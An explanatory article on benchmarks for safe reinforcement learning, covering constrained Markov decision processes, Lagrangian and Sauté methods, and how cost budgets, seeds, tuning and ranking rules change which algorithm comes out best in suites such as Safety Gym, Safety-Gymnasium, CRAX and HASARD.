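# Choosing benchmark environments for safe reinforcement learning across different safety objectives

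## What a safe reinforcement learning benchmark measures

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which some errors do damage. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to maximise an expected score in problems where it is important to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during learning, deployment or both.

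That definition leaves open what counts as safe, and when. A benchmark suite, a set of test environments with fixed rules for training and comparing methods, must specify both before it can produce a score.

### A delivery robot among vases

In a simple example, a wheeled robot carries parcels across a room with several vases on the floor. The program that steers the robot is the *agent*. The room is its *environment*, which consists of the possible states (where the robot, the parcels and the vases are), the actions the robot can take, the dynamics that turn one state into the next, and a reward, perhaps 1 point for each parcel delivered. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, often with some randomness. One run of the task, say 1,000 time steps, is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between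 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment.

Rewarding the robot only for parcels does not protect the vases. A designer could deduct points for each contact, but would have to guess how large the penalty should be relative to the reward for a parcel. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) explains that the agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large, and that the designer cannot check the figure before training. Designers usually address this by having the environment output a second number, the *cost*, separately from the reward. Here the cost is 1 on every step in which the robot touches a vase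 and 0 otherwise, so an episode with 20 such steps has a total cost of 20.

### The safety condition

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a task like this one, with states, actions, a reward, and dynamics in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more safety constraints. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give it a form general enough to cover most of the field:

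maximise V(π) over all policies π, subject to f(π) ≤ 0.

V(π) is the expected return of policy π. The function f assigns each policy one number, based on how the designer has specified harm, such as by a cost and a threshold or a list of unsafe states. A policy is admissible if f(π) ≤ 0, and the best policy is the admissible one with the highest expected return. The choice of f is the *safety objective*. Wachi and colleagues review seven common safety objectives, from a limit on average cost to limits that must hold with certainty at every time step.

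That choice matters a great deal. Suppose two delivery robots have finished training. The steady robot brushes against vases for exactly 20 steps in every episode, so its average cost is 20. The erratic robot touches nothing in 95 of 100 episodes but scrapes along the vases for 300 steps in each of the other five, so its average cost is 15.

| Safety condition | f(π) | Steady robot | Erratic robot |
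|---|---|---|---|
| Average total cost of at most 25 | expected total cost − 25 | −5: safe | −10: safe |
| At most a 10% chance of any contact in an episode | probability of contact − 0.1 | 0.9: unsafe | −0.05: safe |
| Total cost of at most 25 in every episode | 1 − probability that total cost ≤ 25 | 0: safe | 0.05: unsafe |

The room, the vases, the cost signal and each robot's behaviour are the same in every row. Both robots pass on average cost, so the one that delivers more parcels wins. Each of the other two conditions rules out a different one of the robots, however many parcels it delivers.

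### Five choices behind every score

Anyone who builds or uses a benchmark therefore makes at least five choices:

1. the dynamics of the environment;
2. what the cost records;
3. the safety condition f and its budget, the largest total cost per episode that still passes;
4. whether violations during training count, or only those of the finished policy;
5. how reward and safety combine into a ranking.

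Benchmarks differ widely in the dynamics they simulate. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) simulates robots that navigate, walk and reach in three dimensions. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) covers operations research problems in which the agent switches power generators on and off or schedules batches in a chemical plant. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) lets users query the equations of motion in symbolic form and inject repeatable disturbances, so the comparison can include control methods that need a model of the system.

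The cost can record different kinds of events even within one suite. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the agent incurs cost for touching or displacing a vase, for entering a hazardous area that offers no physical resistance, or for moving too fast. Some costs in CRAX are a flat 1 per unsafe step, while others grow with how deep into a forbidden zone a foot lands. In the scheduling tasks of Ramanujam and colleagues, the simulator trims an infeasible order to what the inventory allows and adds a cost for the gap between the proposed and feasible orders. Part of the cost therefore records bad proposals whose consequences the simulator has already prevented, so a high total does not necessarily mean much damage.

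These two choices are set in the environment's code, so everyone who downloads it gets them, but the other three mostly are not. Ray and colleagues write that the environments in Safety Gym, the suite released with their paper, supply costs but "do not specify the choice of constraint function or constraint threshold", which they leave to the algorithm and its human designer. Papers normally state the budget in their experimental set-up. But the name of an environment does not fix the budget, so a reader who compares two results on "the same task" can easily miss that the tasks were different.

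Budgets vary between papers, and the budget sets both the difficulty of a task and its standard of safety. Ji and colleagues and Tomilin and colleagues both use 25. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses 25 for hazards and 20 for pillars. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses 0 on tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. A cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero in practically every episode, so a budget of 0 turns a limit on the average into a requirement of no violations at all. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a bound of zero may ruin the reward and that a loose cost function may fail to protect the agent.

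Even when the budget is agreed, the way cost is summed can differ. Tomilin and colleagues define their constraint on discounted cost, in which later harm counts for less, but they call a policy safe if its undiscounted cost stays below 25. The test therefore uses a slightly different f from the definition, and a stricter one, because discounting can only shrink a sum of non-negative costs.

Many papers decide whether to count safety violations during training without stating their choice. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmark studies compare methods only on the return and cost of the final policy. By that measure, a delivery robot that broke 400 vases while learning and none afterwards would get a perfect safety score. The score would be reasonable if the robot learned only in simulation, but not if it broke the vases in somebody's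 house. Some papers report violations both during and after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) separately reports the rate of violations in testing and the number in training, while Tomilin and colleagues report training violations in an appendix and leave them out of their main ranking.

### How the ranking rule picks the winner

Reward and safety conflict, so ranking methods requires a rule for weighing one against the other, and there is no standard rule. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that keeps it. Among agents that keep it, one ranks above another if it is better on return or on average cost over training and no worse on the other measure. Ji and colleagues mark as best the method with the highest reward within the budget. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses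 the ratio of reward to cost when neither of two methods is better on both. In the experiments on dead-ends avoidance, each method's threshold is tuned until all the methods reach similar safety in testing, and only then are they compared.

The published figures of Ji and colleagues show how much the rule matters. The results below are for three of the nine methods they tested, on a task in which a simple robot must reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards. Reward is relative to PPO, a common algorithm that ignores cost, and the costs are converted here from multiples of the budget.

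| Method | Reward (PPO = 1) | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.78 | 27.5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.72 | 22.8 |
| PCPO | 0.71 | 20.5 |

Which of the nine methods ranks first depends on the cost budget. TRPO-Lagrangian is best with the budget of 25, but for the same policies, CPO would rank first with a budget of 28 and PCPO with a budget of 21. PCPO also has the best ratio of reward to cost. These comparisons are a little unfair, because all three methods trained against a budget of 25 and would have behaved differently under another, and a gap of 0.01 in reward is probably noise.

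CRAX shows the same thing on a larger scale. Tomilin and colleagues ran eight methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. For each method, they reported "wins", the number of the 24 settings in which it earned the highest reward while staying safe, and the percentage of settings in which it was safe at all. P3O, which raises a penalty when the agent violates the constraint, had the most wins, 8, and was safe in 71% of settings. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight on cost as it trains, was the safest method, at 96% of settings, but had only 2 wins. Plain PPO, which ignores cost, was safe in only 12% of settings but also had 2 wins, so ranking by wins alone would tie it with the safest method.

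### Where the variety came from

Researchers disagreed about what to measure before the benchmarks existed. In their 2015 survey of the field, García and Fernández sorted methods into those that change the optimisation criterion (the quantity the agent tries to maximise) and those that change the exploration process (how the agent tries things out while learning).

Within the branch that changes the criterion they distinguished four kinds:

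- **Worst-case criteria** prefer the policy whose worst outcome is best. In an example that the survey takes from Matthias Heger, one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but can fall to 44 + 2γ, while another gets 310 + 2γ every time. Expected return favours the former by a single point, and the worst-case criterion favours the latter by 266.
- **Risk-sensitive criteria** fold return and risk into one quantity, with a parameter for how much risk matters. Risk may mean the variance of the return or the probability of entering an error state.
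- **Constrained criteria** maximise return while keeping other expected quantities within bounds. The general form with f grew out of this group.
- **Other criteria** come largely from finance, such as value-at-risk, a loss level that outcomes exceed only with a small set probability.

Methods in the exploration branch can leave the criterion unchanged. Some use outside knowledge. For example, a person might first drive the delivery robot around the room, or take over when it reaches an unfamiliar corner. Others use a measure of risk to choose which untried actions the agent should attempt.

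García and Fernández note that most methods that change the optimality criterion aim for a safe final policy and do little to prevent harm during learning, although constrained methods can also confine exploration to the region considered safe. Most exploration methods are designed to prevent harm during learning. A benchmark that scores only the final policy therefore doesn't measure whether they achieve their main purpose.

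Some methods have no f. A worst-case or variance-based method may use only the reward, with no cost or budget. Ray and colleagues consider such methods inadequate because they mix up task performance with safety, and propose constraints as the standard for the field. That would make scores easier to compare, and it suits the delivery robot, because breaking a vase and delivering a parcel are different kinds of outcome. García and Fernández found constraints intuitive, but cautioned that many constrained problems are computationally intractable and that someone has to choose the constraint's parameters correctly.

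García and Fernández also doubted that one measure of risk could serve every domain. They reproduce a small grid world by Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki in which the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, error states end the episode with no penalty, and each move goes astray with probability 0.21. A policy that heads straight for the error states has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals, because it fails consistently. The worst outcome is the same for all policies, so neither variance nor the worst case distinguishes the dangerous policy from the sensible one. García and Fernández concluded that these criteria may not generalise to every risky domain, and that finding measures that do is an open issue. Their argument concerns the risk measure a method uses, but it also applies to comparisons between methods. A variance-minimising method could do badly in this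 grid world because its measure of risk does not suit the environment, however good the algorithm is.

Researchers compare methods even when their safety objectives differ. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method meant to guarantee safety, arguing that any violation by a real robot may damage property or kill people. It reports the three averages that Ray and colleagues recommend: return, cost per episode, and cost over the whole of training. The method earned about 95% of the reward of the baselines, with a standard deviation of 9 points. Two of those baselines, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, aim only to keep average cost within a budget. The 5% gap could come from a weakness in the algorithm, from the attempt to guarantee safety, or from noise, and the averages cannot show which.

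## Keeping average cost within a budget

Most experiments in safe reinforcement learning use the same safety objective, which is to keep a policy's average cost within a budget. Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium, CRAX and HASARD (a suite built on a video game) all use it, and the first three also share a budget of 25. These experiments should therefore be the most likely to produce a stable ranking of methods.

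### The expected-cost constraint

Write c_t for the cost at time step t and d for the cost budget. A policy π satisfies the expected-cost constraint if

J_c(π) = E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where E is the average over the episodes that π produces. In the general form from the previous section, f(π) = J_c(π) − d. Some papers multiply each c_t by γ^t, as they do with rewards.

In the experiments of Ray and colleagues, each cost c_t is 0 or 1, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the budget d is 25, so the robot may spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe. A designer can set a separate budget for each kind of harm. Safety Gym outputs a cost for each kind, but Ray and colleagues combined them into one constraint, so a step spent touching a vase counts the same as one spent colliding with a moving object.

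The constraint is appealing partly because it takes little extra code to implement. Total cost is a sum over time steps, just like the return, so an algorithm that can estimate and improve expected return can do the same for expected cost.

### A Lagrangian method, step by step

Lagrangian methods turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by giving cost a price. The combined objective is

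L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

where J_r(π) is the expected return and λ is the *multiplier*. Training looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible while λ moves to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, a larger λ makes L smaller, so λ rises and violations become more expensive. If the policy is under budget, λ falls, possibly to zero, and the objective becomes reward alone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

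One round of training goes as follows:

1. **Collect data.** The agent runs its current policy for a number of episodes. Two neural networks, the critics, learn to predict future reward and future cost.
2. **Score the actions.** For each action taken, the algorithm estimates how much more reward it brings than the policy's usual behaviour in that state (the reward advantage, A_r) and how much more cost (the cost advantage, A_c). It combines them as A_r − λA_c.
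3. **Update the policy.** Actions with a positive combined score become more likely. PPO-Lagrangian makes this change with PPO, which *clips* the update to limit how far an action's probability can move. TRPO-Lagrangian uses TRPO, which keeps the whole new policy within a set distance of the old one, known as a trust region.
4. **Update the multiplier.** The algorithm sets λ to max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_c − d)), where Ĵ_c is the average cost just measured and η is a step size.

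Suppose the delivery robot finds a shortcut that earns 3 extra points of reward but adds one expected contact with a vase. At λ = 2, the shortcut raises the combined score by 3 − 2 = 1, so the robot takes it more often. At λ = 4, the shortcut lowers the score by 1, so the robot stops taking it.

### Why the cost oscillates

Steps 3 and 4 keep adjusting to each other's results. For example, suppose that for any fixed λ the robot's policy would eventually settle at 65 − 20λ contact steps per episode, and that each round of training closes half the remaining gap to that level. The budget is 25, so λ should be 2. We set η to 0.05 and start λ at 0.

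| Round | Multiplier λ | Contact steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65 |
| 1 | 2 | 45 |
| 2 | 3 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 |
| 6 | 1.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 1.75 | 27.5 |
| 8 | 1.875 | 27.5 |

The robot first meets its budget in round 2, but by then λ has climbed to 3, and this overly large penalty pushes the cost down to 15. While the robot is under budget, λ drops below 2, and by round 7 the robot is over budget again. The swings die out in this example. In real training, the measured cost is noisy and the policy's response to λ changes as it learns, so the swings may persist.

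*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains this in terms of control engineering. The multiplier is a running sum of the amounts by which cost has exceeded the budget. Engineers call this integral control, and on its own it tends to overshoot. The PID method adds a term for the current excess and another for the rate at which cost is changing, so the multiplier responds before the sum has built up.

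*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) suggests a second possible cause. The critics learn mostly from behaviour outside the safe region or near its edge, so their reward estimates may be unreliable once the policy is inside the region.

The evidence that PID control helps is fairly good but not unanimous. Ji and colleagues found that a PID version had rewards close to PPO-Lagrangian's during training and exceeded the budget by a wide margin less often. In CRAX, PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier violated the constraint less during training than PPO-Lagrangian on every easy-level task where either violated it. But *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a controller that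 also estimates outside disturbances and includes the ordinary and PID updates as special cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier.

Two other methods that do well in CRAX handle the constraint differently:

- **FOCOPS**, from *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), works out the best constraint-satisfying policy within a trust region around the current one, and then trains the neural network to imitate it.
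- **P3O**, from *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), subtracts a penalty only when the policy is over budget, and in the CRAX version the weight on that penalty grows for as long as the violation lasts.

FOCOPS still includes a penalty on cost. *CSPO* (2026) gives the ideal FOCOPS policy as each action's current probability multiplied by an exponential of A_r − νA_c, where ν serves as λ.

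### Safety Gym and the case for constraints

OpenAI published Safety Gym in 2019 along with a proposal to make constrained reinforcement learning the standard formalism for safe exploration. One of Ray and colleagues' reasons was the difficulty of guessing the right penalty in advance. They had several others:

- A fixed penalty, even one that leads to a safe final policy, does nothing to ensure safety during training.
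- Safety engineering already works by keeping systems away from hazards, which is a constraint on their states and behaviour.
- Safety requirements usually have a point beyond which further reductions no longer make the system meaningfully safer. A budget expresses that point, and multi-objective reinforcement learning has no standard equivalent.
- A cost for hitting a person applies whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product says little about how to assemble another. Ray and colleagues conjecture that costs will therefore transfer better between tasks.

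Ray and colleagues also respond to an objection from researchers working on alignment, the problem of getting agents to behave as their users intend. The objection is that people will make mistakes in writing cost functions, as they do with reward functions, so constraints may only move the mistakes from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that an algorithm can learn cost functions from human data, just as it can learn rewards. Constraints are therefore compatible with learning from human data, but an agent with a badly specified cost is still unsafe.

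These are reasons to use a separate cost and a threshold, but not reasons to constrain the average rather than something else. Ray and colleagues mention alternatives within the same framework, such as limiting the probability of a high cost, the cost in the worst fraction of episodes, or the cost in each state. They used the average in their experiments, and most later benchmarks have done the same.

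The suite has 18 constrained environments, which combine three robots (a simple one called Point, a two-wheeled Car and a four-legged Doggo), three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two densities of hazards. Another nine have no hazards and are for debugging. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route.

Averaged over the 18 environments, PPO-Lagrangian earned 24% of the reward of ordinary PPO, and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 33%. Both stayed close to the budget, with only 2–3% of PPO's excess cost. CPO, an older trust-region method that recalculates its penalty at every update, earned 78% of PPO's reward but had 59% of its excess cost. Because Ray and colleagues rank every unsafe agent below every safe one, the Lagrangian methods ranked highest. This result contradicted the original CPO paper, whose lead author, Joshua Achiam,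 also co-wrote the Safety Gym paper.

The Doggo results show a weakness of this kind of safety score, because a robot that gets nowhere can easily stay within a budget. PPO-Lagrangian kept its excess to about 2% of PPO's but earned no reward. Ordinary PPO had learned to walk, so the robot's body doesn't explain the lack of reward.

### Safety-Gymnasium

Ji and colleagues rebuilt the suite on still-supported software in 2023. They added two robots, tasks with speed limits, camera input, a pair of dexterous hands and multi-agent tasks, and tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments.

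Their results differed by type of task. In the speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% lower cost and 45% lower reward than PPO, and the methods performed similarly. In the navigation tasks, which are much more random, cost oscillated more and the best method varied by task.

Which algorithm stays within the budget more often depends on the tasks in the suite, even with one safety objective and one budget. In a count from their published figures, CPO stayed within the budget in all 6 single-agent speed-limit tasks and 8 of 20 navigation tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian did so in 5 of 6 and 14 of 20.

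Whether a method stays within the budget also depends on its implementation. Ji and colleagues compared their code with the older code released alongside Safety Gym. On the task where the Point robot must reach goals among hazards, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget in their version, with an average cost of 37.5, but met it in the older one, with an average cost of about 19 and more reward.

### CRAX

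CRAX, released in June 2026, runs simulation and training on a graphics processor. Tomilin and colleagues measured peak speeds 25 to 180 times those of Safety-Gymnasium. Their full evaluation took two weeks on one processor, and they estimate it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

The eight tasks are:

- Point Goal, Point Push and Point Circle: a small robot reaches goals, pushes a block or follows a circular path, while avoiding hazards or staying inside a boundary.
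- Humanoid Velocity and Humanoid Height: a two-legged robot moves forward under a speed limit or a low ceiling.
- Spider Lift: a six-legged robot walks while keeping certain feet off the ground.
- Walker Pathway: a two-legged robot steps between hazard zones.
- Reacher Reach: a robot arm reaches for a target without crossing hazards.

Tomilin and colleagues trained every method ten times in each of the 24 settings (a task at one of three levels), with a different random seed and 500 million steps for each run. They then evaluated each final policy over 128 episodes.

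The first two results columns below show the published wins and safety rates. The last two are recalculated from the published averages and exclude the hardest level of Spider Lift, for reasons given below.

| Method | Wins | Settings in which it was safe | Wins if costs up to 27 pass | Average share of the best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 6 | 56% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 6 | 42% |
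| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 5 | 32% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 1 | 57% |
| PPO (ignores cost) | 2 | 12% | 2 | 13% |
| PPO-PID | 1 | 79% | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Cost | 1 | 50% | 1 | 41% |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 25% | 1 | 19% |

CRPO improves reward when cost is under budget and reduces cost when it is over. PPO-Cost subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. PPO-Sauté adds the remaining budget to the agent's observations.

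The last column shows each method's reward as a share of the best safe reward in that setting, or zero if the method was unsafe. On this measure, P3O, which leads on wins, and PPO-Lagrangian, which leads on safety, are nearly tied. If methods are allowed to exceed the cost budget slightly, P3O ties with FOCOPS on wins, and CRPO is one win behind them. All of these scoring rules use the same trained policies and safety objective.

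Such a small tolerance can change the order because most of the better methods' failures are narrow. All five of PPO-PID's failures had average costs between 25.2 and 26.5, and most of P3O's seven were within a few tenths of that range. Methods like these are designed to use the whole budget, so small errors will put some policies just above it. A pass-or-fail rule treats those policies the same as one from ordinary PPO with an average cost of 461 on Point Push. The graded measure that Ray and colleagues used avoids this problem by counting how far a policy is over budget.

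Some of the wins have little to do with safety. Ordinary PPO won the easiest level of Humanoid Height and the middle level of Walker Pathway because its costs there, 20.2 and 21.8, were already below the budget. An environment can't test whether other methods enforce the constraint if an agent that ignores cost is already safe there. P3O won the hardest level of Spider Lift with a reward of 0.1, while PPO earned 15.6 but exceeded the budget, and every other safe method earned 0. The recalculated columns omit this win because it is hard to call it a success.

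Tomilin and colleagues also compared P3O, FOCOPS, PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID during training at the easiest level. P3O learned fastest on average but had the most excess cost on every task except Point Circle. On Humanoid Velocity, its cost averaged more than twice the budget during training, though it finished within budget. So although P3O had the most wins, it would be a poor choice for learning on a physical robot.

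When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, it adapted to each, but tightening the budget by 10 reduced reward considerably more than loosening it by 10 increased reward.

### Seeds and tuning

CRAX runs fast enough that Tomilin and colleagues could check how much such results depend on chance. They trained all eight methods with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each task and measured the 95% confidence interval around the average final score. With two seeds, the half-width of the interval was about 90% of the average. It fell to 40% with three seeds and 22% with five, then shrank only slowly as more seeds were added.

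Using few seeds can also make a result look more certain than it is. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

Ray and colleagues used three seeds. Averaging over 18 environments removes some of the noise from their headline figures, but their results for individual environments are less reliable. Results can remain uncertain even with ten seeds. In CRAX, the half-width with ten was around 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. On the easiest level of Walker Pathway, P3O earned the highest reward at 9,137, followed by PPO-Sauté at 9,095 and PPO-Lagrangian at 8,974. With uncertainty that large, any of the three could easily have come first.

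Tuning can matter even more. In a separate test with three seeds, Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clip setting from 0.3 to 0.1, which restricts each policy update more. On the easiest level of Point Push, this raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81. FOCOPS, which has no clip setting, earned a reward of about 50 in the same test.

In the main CRAX results, which use a clip of 0.3, FOCOPS ranked first on Point Push at all three levels. Its lead may be due more to a poor clip setting for the other algorithms than to a better way of handling constraints. With the lower clip, average cost was 24.9 for PPO-Lagrangian, 25.1 for PPO-PID and 25.9 for P3O, so only PPO-Lagrangian would pass under the strict rule.

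The clip setting is unrelated to safety. Tomilin and colleagues found that reward generally depended strongly on shared settings like this one and much less on settings specific to each safety method, while cost mostly stayed near the budget. Ranking safe policies by reward therefore partly measures how well someone tuned the underlying learner.

PPO-Sauté was an exception. On Point Goal, one value of its budget discount gave an average cost of about 100, and another gave a cost of 0.2 with a slightly negative reward. Its safety score of 25% comes from one configuration, so it isn't enough to judge the underlying idea.

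### HASARD

The suites above mostly give the agent a list of numbers, such as joint positions and distances to hazards. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) instead gives it a first-person view of 160 × 120 pixels, in six environments built on the engine of the video game Doom.

The harms are more varied than in most robot suites. The agent may have to climb down a cave without falling too far, shoot distant enemies without hitting bystanders, jump between platforms over lava, or carry weapons without exceeding its capacity. Costs increase with severity, so a longer fall incurs a higher cost, and every cost is avoidable. The three levels can add new problems as well as change numerical settings. In the weapon-carrying task, for example, the second level hides the weapons behind obstacles, and the third adds acid pits and decoys that have weight but no value.

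Unlike CRAX, HASARD tests whether an agent can recognise a hazard in an image, remember what is out of view and predict where a bystander will be when a rocket lands. Its physics is not accurate, so it is of little use for studying how to control a real robot's legs. CRAX is better for measuring the effect of vision, because the same task can give the agent either numbers or images as input. CRAX agents earned less reward and had more trouble staying within budget when given images, and on five of the eight tasks no method, including ordinary PPO, learned anything useful from images.

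However, both suites have the same safety objective, which is to keep average cumulative cost below a threshold. A method that does well in CRAX and HASARD can control average cost in two very different settings, but we can't infer from either result how it would do under a stricter kind of limit.

### What the average hides

A limit on average cost only weakly limits the cost of any single episode. If costs are never negative and their average is at most d, the share of episodes with a cost of k or more can be as high as d/k. For example, with a budget of 25, episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a robot could stay within budget by acting safely in 39 out of 40 episodes and unsafely at every step of the other one.

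Real results are less extreme, but the spread can still be large. *Saute RL* gives the distribution of costs during training for a task in which a wheeled robot must reach a goal:

| Method | Average cost | 90% of episodes at or below | 99% of episodes at or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

PID-Lagrangian has a lower average cost than TRPO-Lagrangian but a higher 99th percentile, so choosing by average would select the method whose worst episodes are worse. These are training episodes, so some of the spread probably comes from the policies changing as they learned.

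Published averages can also hide differences between policies. CRAX averages costs over ten separately trained policies, so a method could pass with five policies that have zero cost and five that have an average cost of 48. An engineer who deploys one policy needs to know how often training produces a bad one. Averaging over time can similarly hide variation within a run. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that average cost per step, their measure of safety during training, can be the same for a steady run as for one with large swings.

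None of this matters much if the harm adds up. Suppose each contact wears down the delivery robot's bumper, which lasts for 10,000 contacts. With an average of 25 per episode, the owner will replace it about every 400 episodes, whether the contacts come evenly or in bursts. Energy use, tyre wear and small delays add up in much the same way. For these, the average determines the total harm, and a stricter limit would reduce reward without any benefit.

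A constraint on average cost assumes that 100 units of cost in one episode are no worse than one unit in each of 100 episodes, and that good episodes can make up for bad ones. This is reasonable for scuffs on a bumper, but not for the bystanders in HASARD's shooting task if they stand for real people, because an episode in which nobody is hurt doesn't undo an injury in an earlier one.

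## Limits that hold in every episode or at every step

If a safe episode cannot make up for an injury in an earlier one, the safety objective has to limit cost in each episode or at each step rather than on average. Researchers mainly use three conditions of this kind. In the formulas below, s_t is the state and c_t the cost at time step t, an episode runs from step 0 to step T, and P is the probability over the episodes that a policy produces.

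A *joint chance constraint* limits how often an episode contains any violation at all:

P(s_t is unsafe for at least one t) ≤ δ.

The designer specifies the set of unsafe states and the tolerance δ.

An *almost-sure budget* limits the total cost of every episode:

P(c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T ≤ d) = 1.

An *almost-sure per-step limit* has no running total and applies to each step separately:

P(c_t ≤ ξ) = 1 for every t.

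In mathematics, "almost surely" means "with probability 1". The limit ξ can also change from step to step, as a speed limit changes along a road.

To compare the conditions, let c_t be the force with which the delivery robot touches a vase, as a fraction of the force that would break it. Any contact counts as unsafe, and the limits are δ = 0.1, d = 2 and ξ = 0.5.

| Robot | Behaviour | Chance constraint | Budget per episode | Per-step limit |
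|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | leans on a vase at 0.1 for 30 steps in every episode | fails: contact in 100% of episodes | fails: total of 3 | passes |
| Brisk | knocks a vase once, at 0.9, in every episode | fails: contact in 100% of episodes | passes: total of 0.9 | fails |
| Unreliable | touches nothing in 95% of episodes, but presses at 0.9 for 10 steps in the rest | passes: contact in 5% of episodes | fails: total of 9 in some episodes | fails |

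Each robot passes exactly one test. On average cost, the unreliable robot would come out best, at 0.45 per episode against 0.9 and 3.

### Carrying the remaining budget

An almost-sure budget is awkward for an ordinary policy, because whether an action is acceptable depends on how much cost the agent has already run up. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, solve this by making the remaining budget part of the state:

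1. Each episode starts with a remaining budget of z_0 = d.
2. After each step, the environment sets z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t)/γ. Without discounting (γ = 1), this simply subtracts the latest cost.
3. The agent observes z_t along with everything else it normally observes.
4. While z_t is at least 0, the agent receives its usual reward. Once z_t is negative, it receives a large penalty instead.

Costs are never negative, so an agent that exceeds its budget can't get back under it. The total cost therefore stays within the budget exactly when the remaining budget, z_t, stays at or above 0 throughout the episode. This turns the episode limit into a limit at each step, c_t ≤ z_t. For example, if a robot with a budget of 2 has already used 1.7, a contact with a cost of 0.2 would keep it within the budget, but one with a cost of 0.4 would not.

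All of this happens in a wrapper around the environment, so the learning algorithm hardly has to change. Sootla and colleagues used the wrapper with PPO, TRPO and three other algorithms.

The conversion is exact only if the penalty is infinite. With a finite penalty, the agent may still accept a small chance of exceeding the limit if the reward is large enough. In a double-pendulum task, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but raising it to 10,000 or more increased the number again, though only partly. Sootla and colleagues attribute this increase to numerical problems in training.

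The Sauté RL paper trained each method with five seeds and tested the policies on 100 episodes each. In the single-pendulum swing-up task, the Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC never exceeded the budget, whereas the Lagrangian versions and CPO sometimes did. In Safety Gym, a few Sauté episodes went over budget. Sauté has also done worse elsewhere, as in CRAX.

No finite number of test episodes can show that a policy satisfies an almost-sure constraint, although a benchmark can show that it violates one. For example, a policy that exceeds the budget in 3% of episodes has about a 5% chance of completing 100 episodes without exceeding it.

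On the double pendulum, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO kept their average cost within the budget, but the cost was low from some starting positions and high from others. Varying the starting state can therefore distinguish an almost-sure budget from an average one, even when the dynamics are deterministic.

They also show whether the agent needs to know its remaining budget. When Sootla and colleagues hid z_t in the double-pendulum task, the agent became overcautious and performed much worse. Hiding z_t did little harm in the swing-up task, where all episodes start in nearly the same position, because the remaining budget was similar at the same point in every episode.

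Since z_0 is part of the starting state, one policy can learn to handle many budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy on budgets drawn at random from 5 to 100 and tested it at 40 and 80. This policy stayed within those budgets more reliably than one trained only at 60. A benchmark could therefore compare methods at several budgets without retraining them for each one.

### Correcting single actions

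A different approach leaves the policy alone and corrects its actions just before the robot carries them out. The *safety layer* is a simple example. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, a benchmark discussed below, write it as a small optimisation problem that the program solves at every step:

choose the action a closest to the proposed action, subject to c + g·a ≤ ξ.

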